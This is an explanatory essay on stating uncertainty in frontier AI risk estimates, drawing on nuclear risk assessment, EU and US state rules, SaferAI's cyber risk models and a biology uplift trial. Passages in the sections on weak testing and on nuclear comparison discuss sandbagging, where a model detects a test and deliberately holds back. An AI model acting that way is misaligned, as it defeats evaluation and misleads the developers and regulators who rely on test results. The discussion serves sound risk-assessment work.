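# How Frontier AI Risk Estimates Should State Their Uncertainty

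## Risk estimates for frontier AI and the three kinds of uncertainty in them

A frontier AI risk estimate is a judgement, in words or numbers, of how likely a highly capable general-purpose AI model is to contribute to serious harm, and how large that harm would be. Pairing likelihood with size comes from safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on an international safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. For frontier models, the harms at issue are large, such as a biological attack by people whom a model coached, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model that its operators can no longer shut down.

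The company that builds a frontier model usually estimates its risk, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. It uses the estimate to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and to whom, whether its own staff may use the model heavily before release, and what safeguards to add. In each case the company compares the estimate, formally or informally, with a risk threshold, which is the highest level of risk that it or a regulator will accept. The company also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. An estimate of one in a thousand a year is well below a threshold of one in a hundred, but it is much less reassuring if the analyst would not be very surprised by a true risk of one in twenty.

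### How a risk model produces a number

A numerical risk estimate comes from a risk model, which is a set of scenarios leading to harm, with numbers for how often each one starts, how likely each later step is and how bad the result would be. The most mature method for building such models is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed for nuclear plants. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), PRA was first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. That study used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of electrical power, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from such a failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that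 could cause it.

For illustration, suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generator fails to start one time in a hundred, and one time in five the crew doesn't restore power soon enough to prevent an accident. The product, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2, is 0.0002 accidents a year, or one in five thousand years. This is a frequency, the number of events expected in a given period, and unlike a probability it can be greater than one.

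A model of AI misuse can have the same structure. Suppose twenty groups a year attempt some kind of attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success without the AI system and a 1.5 per cent chance with it. The uplift, or increase in the chance of succeeding at a harmful task from using the system, is half a percentage point. The system adds an average of 20 × 0.005, or 0.1, successful attacks a year. Multiplying this by the damage of a typical attack gives the expected harm the system adds each year.

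The figure of 0.1 attacks a year is a point estimate, a single number without a range, but it rests on a guess that the uplift is half a percentage point. An analyst might instead give equal weight to five possible values: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 8.2 percentage points. The median, the value with as much weight above it as below, is 0.5. The mean, the average of the five, is 2. The 80th percentile, the value at or below which 80% of the weight lies, is 1. The mean is above the 80th percentile because of the single high value, and using the mean instead of the median raises the estimate from 0.1 added attacks a year to 0.4. Estimates of rare disasters are very often lopsided in this way, so a reader learns little from "our best estimate" unless the report states which of these figures it is.

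### Chance, ignorance and the three kinds of ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in what happens, which remains even if the model and its inputs are right. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years may know that it runs late one day in five and still not know whether it will be late tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A newcomer who has caught the bus three times does not know whether it runs late one day in five or every other day, and a few more weeks of catching it will reduce that uncertainty.

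A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) already represents chance, or aleatory uncertainty, through its accident sequences and their frequencies, so the analyst doesn't need to state it separately. The analyst does need to state how far to trust those sequences and frequencies. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides this epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

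NUREG-1855, Revision 1, by Drouin and colleagues, is Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance for plant owners who use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to support a request to the regulator, and for the staff who judge the request. The NRC had encouraged the use of PRA in all regulatory matters since a 1995 policy statement, and the industry's own PRA standard required analysts to identify their uncertainties but didn't explain how. In 2003 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended guidance on sensitivity and uncertainty analysis. The NRC issued a first version in 2009 and the revision in March 2017, drawing on a public workshop and a trial of the method on a test case. The procedure has seven stages. In Stage A the owner and the NRC decide whether the guidance applies to the decision, and in Stage B the owner checks whether the PRA covers everything the decision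 depends on. Stage C deals with completeness uncertainty, Stage D with parameter uncertainty and Stage E with model uncertainty. In Stage F the owner decides what to do about any uncertainty that could push the result past a threshold, for instance by refining the analysis, changing the proposal or adding compensating measures. In Stage G the NRC staff review the request, and the owner must offer more justification the closer the result is to the threshold. Drouin and colleagues expect the parties to go back and forth between stages.

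Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the right values of the model's inputs. In a reactor PRA, these inputs include how often power fails, how often a pump breaks down and how often an operator makes a given mistake. Drouin and colleagues have the analyst express uncertainty about each input as a probability distribution, which represents degrees of belief in the possible values, and then carry the distributions through the calculation to get a distribution for the result. Many of the NRC's thresholds apply to the mean of that distribution, so the gap between mean and median has regulatory consequences. In the misuse example, the number of groups and the uplift are both uncertain parameters.

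Model uncertainty arises where analysts can represent some aspect of the plant in several ways, "none of which is clearly more correct than another", and where the choice affects the result. The guidance's examples include how the seals on a reactor coolant pump behave once they lose cooling, and whether a safety function needs one pump or two, which changes the structure of the fault tree. Analysts usually choose one approach, record it as an assumption, and test how much the result changes under the alternatives. An AI counterpart would be the choice between modelling an attack as a fixed chain of steps that must all succeed and modelling it as a search in which a group that fails at one step looks for another way.

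Completeness uncertainty comes from risk contributors that the model omits. The analyst may know of the omission, as when a plant's model excludes earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Analysts usually leave out some effects, such as ageing or the way an organisation runs its plant, because specialists have not agreed on how a PRA should treat them. Other contributors are missing because nobody has thought of them. Drouin and colleagues note that a gap in coverage is strictly a limitation of the model rather than an uncertainty, but it leaves the reader uncertain about the full range of ways harm could occur. For example, an estimate of biological misuse through a company's chat product might omit the possibility that someone steals the model and runs it without safeguards.

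The boundaries between the three kinds of uncertainty are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model, but they separate parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty because analysts treat the two differently. They also classify the exclusion of events from a PRA inconsistently, putting it under model uncertainty in an early passage and under completeness uncertainty in their later definitions. The later definitions are more useful because they distinguish whether the analyst has described something correctly from whether the analyst has included it at all.

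### What current rules require

Nuclear guidance does not bind AI companies, and the rules they must follow or have agreed to follow vary a good deal in how much they address uncertainty.

The most detailed comes from the EU, where providers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as a way of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers what the Act calls systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about five to fifteen companies. Measure 3.3 commits a signatory to "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The chapter's glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, so a provider could meet this definition with written scenarios and no numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that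 the Code doesn't define which methods count as state of the art and that the field has reached no consensus.

Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The measure does not use the word "uncertainty". A probability distribution would convey much of the uncertainty in an estimate, but the Code's examples also include an estimate as brief as "moderate". Another example gives probability as "X-Y%" and damage as "X-Y EUR". These look like ranges, but the Code uses them to illustrate a matrix, so X and Y may only be the edges of a cell. The measure also does not specify what share of the analyst's belief should fall between them.

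The Code does require signatories to allow for uncertainty at the next step, when they determine whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to incorporate a safety margin that takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties".

| Place in the Code | What is uncertain | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | When the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any so far | Support the forecast with its assumptions and uncertainties |
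| Measure 4.1 | Sources of risk, the assessment itself, and how well safeguards work | Apply a safety margin |
| Measure 7.3 | How people will use the model and build it into other systems | Explain uncertainties and assumptions in the report to the EU's AI Office |
| Appendix 2.2 | Whether a model is as safe as an earlier one, given measurement error and missing information | Apply a "sufficiently wide" safety margin |
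| Appendix 3.5 | The result when the company could find no qualified outside evaluator | Take the added uncertainty into account in the decision |

A signatory must disclose the uncertainties behind its forecast of when its models will become more dangerous, but no comparable clause covers its estimate of how dangerous its present model is. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin appropriate to the risk, but sets neither its size nor a method of calculating it. The measure gives sensible examples of what the margin should account for, including tests that fail to draw out what a model can do, the track record of similar past assessments, improvements in capability after the assessment, and people getting round the safeguards. But readers cannot tell from a single margin covering all of these which one worries the company most.

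The Code has signatories define their risk tiers by what a model can do and lets them add risk estimates if they choose. A company could therefore apply its margin to a test score, by treating the model as slightly more capable than its score indicates, and never to a probability of harm. The company must still give details of its margins in its report to the AI Office under Measure 7.2, so regulators will at least see what it did.

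The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer (one with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when it deploys a new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The sections that define these duties contain neither "uncertainty" nor "probability". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. This definition gives numerical thresholds for severity but none for likelihood, so two companies could report on the same danger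 and mean quite different things by "material" without either breaking the law.

The closest thing to a rule on uncertainty is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A single figure is arguably misleading if the developer knew that the plausible range spanned a factor of a hundred. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and it would be hard to show that leaving out a range was unreasonable when no standard calls for one. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also permits redactions to protect trade secrets or public safety, if the developer describes their character and justifies them. A developer could therefore redact an input on which the whole estimate depends. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill called the approach "very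 light-touch", which is accurate on this point.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A New York regulator might treat that difference in wording as significant. The definition of catastrophic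 risk, the required summaries and the ban on misleading statements are the same in both states, and none of these provisions mentions uncertainty. Legislators in both states said they wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure, but they did not standardise the form of the estimate.

A company can therefore comply with the European, Californian and New York texts without publishing a range. Guidance on how to state uncertainty has to come from elsewhere, and nuclear practice is the obvious candidate because the question has been part of nuclear licensing longer than any other kind.

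### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

The main objection to applying probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to frontier AI is that an AI model is not much like a reactor. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts in nuclear and aerospace work can specify the ways a system may fail and put bounds on them, but that this is not possible for frontier AI, because the systems have general-purpose capabilities and operate in open-ended environments. Classical PRA assumes that somebody can list the failure modes beforehand. A language model can fail in a way that conceals the error in its output, and its decision logic is opaque even to the people who trained it. Jackson and colleagues go further and say that current risk frameworks cannot handle the number of variables, or the interactions between them, that the full range of AI risks would require.

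A second difficulty is the lack of data. Reactor analysts can count how many pumps of a given type broke down over a given period, but nobody has a comparable count of catastrophes that an AI system helped to cause. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because reactor data are limited too. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that most events in a reactor PRA are relatively rare, that data on them are scarce, and that the uncertainties can be significant. Maintenance records also leave doubts, since an entry does not always make clear whether the fault would have stopped the component from doing its job in an accident. Nuclear analysts still have more data than AI analysts, and more experience of working with scarce data.

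A third difference, which gets less attention, is that a reactor PRA describes one plant as its owner built it and runs it, while an AI model can change after the assessment through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. The European Commission's text lists all of these as grounds for updating a safety report. It also has evaluators guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, a problem that does not arise with reactor parts such as valves.

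The foreword of the nuclear guidance extends its principles and broad guidance to other risk assessment methods and other types of facility, and defenders of the comparison can cite this. On its own, it is weak support, because the document is about licensing reactors and its readers would naturally have thought of other nuclear installations. In the more careful statement of scope, Drouin and colleagues explain that the process applies to advanced reactors and to designs that do not use ordinary water as coolant, but that the numerical screening criteria and the listed sources of uncertainty may not. If the numbers do not transfer safely from one kind of reactor to another, no one should expect them to transfer to a language model.

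The procedure can transfer, and there has been at least one serious attempt to apply it to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose framework Jackson and colleagues review, adapted PRA by replacing probabilities from historical failure data with broad bands of risk, and by requiring assessors to document their assumptions and uncertainty at each step. Jackson and colleagues call the result "robust and defensible". However, Wisakanto co-wrote that review, so the verdict is not independent, and a band can be wrong even when its assumptions and uncertainty are documented.

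A stronger reply rests on the definitions of the three categories, which do not require failure modes to be bounded. Any estimate built from inputs and a structure may have the wrong inputs, have the wrong structure, or leave something out, whether it concerns a household budget or a reactor. The complaint that AI failure modes have no bounds is itself a claim that completeness uncertainty is severe. Drouin and colleagues accept that analysis cannot deal with failure modes that nobody has recognised. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins, monitoring after the decision, and defence in depth, which means keeping several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster.

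The objection therefore mainly weakens the case for trusting AI risk estimates as much as those in a reactor application. Both may report a mean and a 95th percentile, but the AI calculation probably leaves out a much larger share of the risk. An analyst who fully accepts the objection has reason to say more about what the model omits and to give the number less weight in the decision.

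## Sorting the uncertainties of an AI risk model

An analyst has to go through a risk model piece by piece to say what it omits and how far to trust the rest. An uncertainty register records this work by listing every source of uncertainty in the model, with its kind, its treatment and its effect on the result. Drouin and colleagues want the parties to a reactor decision to understand four things about each source of model uncertainty: which part of the assessment it affects, what approach or assumption the analyst used, what that does to the result, and whether it is biased towards overstating the risk. The same four items also work as register columns for parameter and completeness uncertainty. The register leaves out chance variation because the model already represents it.

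In an invented example, an analyst wants to know how often attackers with access to a certain AI system will black out part of a power grid. The analyst expects 0.5 serious attempts a year, or one every two years. To succeed, attackers must complete three steps: get into the power company's network, reach the control systems and shut them down. The AI system's developer will accept at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century.

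The analyst has little evidence on the steps and relies on one result for all of them. Testers used the AI system on three practice tasks and failed all three. The analyst expresses the chance of success at each step as a Beta(1,4) distribution. A beta distribution is a standard way to spread belief over the possible values of a probability, and its two numbers behave roughly like counts of successes and failures. The analyst starts from Beta(1,1), which gives every value from 0 to 1 equal weight, and each failure adds one to the second number, so three failures lead to Beta(1,4). Its mean is 1/(1+4), or 0.2, and 90 per cent of its weight lies between about 0.01 and 0.53. Multiplying the means gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.004 successful attacks a year, which is below the threshold.

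An uncertainty is a parameter uncertainty if more data of the same kind would narrow it. If the testers tried thirty more tasks and succeeded at six, the distribution would become Beta(7,28), which still has a mean of 0.2 but a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.07 instead of 0.16. It is a model uncertainty if another defensible model structure would change the result. For example, practice tasks can't show whether real attackers who fail at a step give up or try again, so the analyst has to assume one or the other. It is a completeness uncertainty if it concerns something missing from the model, such as an attack through a bribed employee in this case.

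### Where uncertainty enters SaferAI's method

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method for building AI risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The uncertainties enter the model before the last step, which combines the estimates by repeated random sampling.

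**Scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories that Murray and colleagues use for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations. They favour those with a historical record, drop the implausible ones, and keep only those where they expect AI to make a difference. Whatever they leave out is completeness uncertainty, and one possible example they give is an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. They think such novel attacks make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months, but the nine models can't be used to check this. The rule about expected uplift should have its own entry in the register. Only seven of the nine models showed uplift from the AI systems of late 2025, so expectations of uplift can be wrong, and the results can't reveal a scenario that the analysts wrongly dropped. The cyber models also count harm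 only in dollars, although an attack on critical infrastructure can kill people.

**Structure.** The method then divides each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. Murray and colleagues take the steps of a cyberattack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Most of the uncertainty at this stage is model uncertainty. They treat every step as either a success or a failure, and acknowledge that this ignores partial success and tactics that improve the odds without being essential. The estimate also depends on how alternative steps combine. If attackers have two ways into a network, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, their chance of getting in is 51 per cent if they can try both independently, but only 30 per cent if trying one rules out the other.

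How finely to divide a step is harder to classify. Drouin and colleagues generally do not count the level of detail as model uncertainty, because an analyst could always add more. Murray and colleagues argue that although experts find narrow questions easier, splitting a step commits the model to particular pathways and misses others that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for different pieces, so that the combined estimate does not correspond to any coherent attack. If more detail can make an estimate worse, the level of detail is a choice between defensible structures and belongs in the register as model uncertainty.

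The analysts estimate the baseline, the risk without AI, from historical frequencies and case studies, and one expert reviews each model. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate is parameter uncertainty, because better incident records would narrow it. The assumption that the historical figures come from a world without useful AI is a modelling choice. Murray and colleagues defend it by noting that most of the data predate attackers' widespread use of AI, and that as late as May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of forty hacking-competition problems. If some attackers were already benefiting from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low, and more records from the same years would not correct the error.

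Murray and colleagues tested the expert review by altering three of the twelve probabilities in one model and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three and correctly judged whether each was too high or too low. For one step, the test raised the estimate from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer proposed 60. This suggests that a reviewer can catch gross errors. It is weaker evidence about the original figures, because there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, and the original reasons carried the warning "source material is weak".

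**Indicators.** The analysts estimate what AI adds from AI systems' results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because controlled studies of uplift are expensive and soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. The second consists of forty real software vulnerabilities. The risk model represents an AI system's ability by the hardest task it can solve, so the tasks must be ranked by difficulty. Cybench ranks them by the time the fastest human team needed, which can make a tedious task look difficult. BountyBench has no reliable ranking, so the analysts had a language model rank the tasks and an expert check a sample. Another defensible ranking could change the estimates, so the choice of ranking is a source of model uncertainty.

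**Uplift.** Experts then estimate how likely a certain kind of attacker is to succeed at this step with an AI system's help, given the hardest task that system can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part. The one scenario they covered, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 estimates from each expert. These ranges express parameter uncertainty in a form the analyst can use directly, but they may be poor measures of the experts' ignorance. If experts recognized when they knew little, they would give wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was only 0.08.

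To cover more scenarios, the analysts also had a language model simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities stayed within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Each group's ranges cover only the uncertainty in its own estimates, so the choice between human and simulated experts is a model uncertainty.

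An analyst can quickly set aside some uncertainties. The method omits uplift estimates for steps that succeed at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. AI can make such a step at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as likely to succeed, so the omission matters little unless a risk model has several such steps.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Using a benchmark score to stand in for real-world ability introduces model uncertainty, even though the score looks like an input with only parameter uncertainty. Running the benchmark a thousand times would pin down the score, but not its link to a criminal group's chance of success against a real company, which rests on expert judgement. Using another benchmark might change that link. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, the human experts raised their uplift estimates more steeply with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench, although the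 choice of tasks may explain the difference. The link is weakest for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), for which the analysts had no suitable benchmark and had to extrapolate from hacking tasks.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. Developers fit AI systems to data instead of designing them component by component, so laboratory results are unlikely to show how a system will behave elsewhere. The classification could still change if researchers collected enough pairs of benchmark scores and measured uplift. The link would then become a curve with uncertain coefficients, and more data would reduce that uncertainty.

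Weak testing is a different problem, because testers who give an AI system poor tools or too few attempts will record less ability than it has. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on accurate evaluations. They expect this uncertainty to matter more than any other parameter once analysts represent it explicitly, because weak testing lowers the estimate in all scenarios at once. In the power-grid example, raising the chance of success at each step from 0.2 to 0.3 takes the result from 0.004 to 0.0135, which is above the threshold. The published method has no term for this error, so it is a completeness entry, but an analyst can add a term. The network in the cyber study accepts a distribution over the AI system's ability in place of a single score. If a better-equipped team later tests the same system, the gap between the two scores is evidence of how much ability the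 weaker testing missed, and the entry becomes parameter uncertainty.

That remedy fails if an AI system detects a test and holds back. Suppose the testers had tried thirty practice tasks and failed them all. The distribution would be Beta(1,31), with a mean of about 0.03, and the estimate would fall to one successful attack in about 65,000 years. If the system was holding back, the extra data would have added only false confidence, and any further test could mislead in the same way. Deliberate underperformance also starts as a completeness entry, since Murray and colleagues mention it as a cause of underestimation but do not model it. An analyst who models it must choose between using one success rate for both tests and real use and using a separate rate for each. Ordinary test results cannot settle that choice, so the entry becomes model uncertainty.

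In one sense, the assumption that two steps are independent means that attackers who succeed at one step are no likelier than others to succeed at the next. This is often false because skill carries over. In the example, if one group in five can do all three steps and the rest can do none, each step still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but so does the whole attack. The result is then 0.1 a year, ten times the threshold. Uncertainty about this dependence is model uncertainty because it concerns how the steps combine. Murray and colleagues reduce it by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. That is enough if attackers can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. But attackers may take steps in another order or repeat them, as Murray and colleagues note, so some dependence could remain unaccounted for.

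Independence may also mean that the analyst's doubts about the two steps are unrelated. This is a claim about evidence, and it is false in the example because the same three failures support all three distributions. If those failures made the analyst too optimistic about one step, they did the same for the others. Drouin and colleagues call this link the state-of-knowledge correlation and treat it as part of parameter uncertainty. A single assumption of independence may therefore need two rows in the register, one for each meaning.

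### The boundary between parameter and model uncertainty

The example shows why Drouin and colleagues concede that there is arguably "no precise distinction" between parameter and model uncertainty. An analyst who thinks attackers get a second try at each step can add the retry to the event tree, or leave the tree alone and raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.36 (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Either change gives a result of about 0.023 a year.

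Analysts still separate parameter uncertainty from structural uncertainty because they treat the two differently. Methods for parameter uncertainty are mature, but analysts seldom treat doubts about a model's structure as formally. They could include several structures and weight each by its credibility, as the NRC did in a 1990 study, but few do. Weighting also has a drawback when the estimate informs a decision. Giving equal weight to a structure in which attackers try once and one in which they try twice produces about 0.014 a year, a rate that neither structure predicts, and hides that the answer depends on how many times attackers try.

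In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) trace the three-way split to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. They point out that classification depends on the problem and the model in use, and that parameter uncertainty is generally conditional on a chosen model. For instance, the chance of success on a single try is an input only if the analyst has decided to model single tries. It therefore makes sense to write down the structural choices before putting ranges on the numbers. When an entry is still hard to classify, it can go under parameter uncertainty if the analyst can defend a distribution over its possible values. Otherwise, the reader needs to see the result under each alternative.

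### The register for the example

The fourth column gives either the result under an alternative assumption or the change that would bring the result to the threshold of 0.01.

| Source of uncertainty | Kind | Present treatment | Effect on the result of 0.004 a year | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Parameter | Single value of 0.5 | Reaches 0.01 at 1.25 attempts | Unknown |
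| Chance of success at each step | Parameter | Beta(1,4) | Reaches 0.01 if all three chances are about 0.27, or if one is 0.5 | Unknown |
| Same evidence behind all three steps | Parameter | None | Raises the mean | Understates risk |
| Practice tasks stand in for real steps | Model | Treats them as equivalent | Reaches 0.01 if the real chances are about 0.27 | Unknown |
| Attackers may try again after failing | Model | One try per step | 0.023 with a second try at every step | Understates risk |
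| Skill carries over between steps | Model | None | Up to 0.1 | Understates risk |
| Weak testing missed some ability | Completeness | None | 0.0135 if each chance is really 0.3 | Understates risk |
| AI system held back during tests | Completeness | None | Unknown, since test results cannot limit it | Understates risk |
| Other routes, such as a bribed employee | Completeness | None | Reaches 0.01 if they add 0.006 a year | Understates risk |

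The register has no row for damage because the threshold counts successful attacks, whatever their size. Six of the nine entries probably understate the risk and none clearly overstates it, so 0.004 is better read as a low estimate than a central one. The entries also overlap. Weak testing and a system that holds back would both raise the same three chances of success, so adding up their separate effects could count some of the risk twice.

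## Parameter uncertainty and how to carry it through the model

The register for the power-grid example has a distribution for each of the three steps but only a single value for the number of attempts, and the estimate of 0.004 attacks a year comes from multiplying means. To get a range for the result, an analyst has to put a distribution on every input that matters and carry them all through the calculation together, which is called propagation. The arithmetic is the same for AI risk as for reactor risk, but the inputs are the weak point because most rest on small samples or judgement.

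### Inputs from counts

If testers try a task n times and fail every time, the true chance of success, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 0.1 after 30 failures and 0.01 after 300. The approximation is poor for small samples. After three failures, 3/n is 1, which rules out nothing, while the exact formula gives 0.63.

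The bound shows which values of p would make the test results surprising, but it doesn't give a degree of belief for each value, so an analyst can't use it in a calculation that needs a distribution. For this reason, Drouin and colleagues do not use such methods for the significant inputs to a reactor assessment. They accept expert judgement and Bayesian updating, in which the analyst starts with a distribution of belief and revises it as data arrive. The power-grid analyst used Bayesian updating to go from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1,4) after three failures.

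With so little data, the choice of starting distribution matters a lot. Another common choice, Beta(0.5,0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1. Three failures turn it into Beta(0.5,3.5), which has a mean of 0.125 instead of 0.2, and multiplying the means then gives about 0.001 attacks a year, a quarter of the original estimate. After thirty more tasks with six successes, the two starting distributions would give means of 0.2 and 0.19, so the choice would hardly matter. An estimate that relies on a handful of tests should include its starting distribution and the result under another.

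Analysts can also start from data on something similar. New reactor designs have no operating history, so Drouin and colleagues suggest using records from existing plants or non-nuclear equipment, with expert judgement on how far those records apply. They expect this to make the uncertainty greater. For a new AI model, the equivalent is test results or trials on its predecessors.

### Inputs from trials

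A randomised trial can measure uplift directly, by giving some people an AI system and others none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned internet access alone, and 77 were assigned internet access plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three of the tasks that model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

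Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the counts are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a Bayesian model that pools data from all five tasks in the trial and allows for differences in skill. It gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this type, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. For the three-task sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

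A risk analyst should enter each of these figures with a note of what it measures and how it was chosen. The ratio of 0.79 is for the preregistered outcome. The ratio of 1.42 applies to a single task and comes from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished. An analyst who applied it to each of three steps would multiply the chance of completing the sequence by 2.9, more than twice the model's figure for the sequence. Entering "no uplift" because the difference was not statistically significant would be just as wrong, because Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

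Even a trial of this size is too small to measure the uplifts that matter in some risk models. The first misuse example assumed an uplift of half a percentage point. If an analyst treats each group's results as counts and starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, the difference between the groups has a posterior mean of −1.4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 4. To measure an uplift of half a point against a baseline of 6 per cent, with a standard error of a quarter of a point, researchers would need around 18,000 people in each group. Uplift estimates for rare successes will therefore probably continue to depend on pooled models and expert judgement.

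The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the sample size. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk, since newer AI systems, better tools and more practised users could all improve performance. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. An analyst who applies the trial to a 2026 system needs a wider range, and must use other sources to decide how much wider.

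### Inputs from experts

Where counts and trials don't provide enough data, analysts ask experts. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Murray and colleagues describe. Each expert first works alone with the full risk model and background material, and gives an estimate with written reasons for every input at every level of AI ability. The organisers take the median for each input, so that outliers count for less, and identify the inputs on which the experts disagree most. The experts then discuss these inputs while skilled forecasters probe their reasoning. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate in private, with no obligation to move towards the group. The organisers combine the second estimates and show the experts the result.

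For each input, the experts give a range, then a best guess, then their confidence in the range, from 50 to 100 per cent. The protocol is meant to reduce overconfidence. Because confidence levels can differ, ranges from different experts are not directly comparable. An expert who gives 0.1 to 0.4 with 60 per cent confidence is making a weaker claim than one who gives the same range with 90 per cent, so the analyst has to fit a separate distribution to each answer.

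The wording of the question also matters. Murray and colleagues want the range to express the expert's doubt about an average, such as the success rate of a certain type of attacker at a certain step. Some of those attackers are more skilled than others, and an expert who gives the spread between the weakest and strongest groups has described chance variation instead. The analyst can't separate that variation from the expert's doubt afterwards.

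### Whether experts' ranges are wide enough

Experts are well calibrated if the truth falls inside their 90 per cent ranges about nine times in ten. Touzet and colleagues call for structured elicitation with calibration, but testing calibration requires questions with known answers, and there are few of these in AI risk. In the cyber study, the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the expert's distance from the group was as high as 0.8 for one expert. This correlation is only a substitute for testing calibration because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, all the experts could still be far from the true value.

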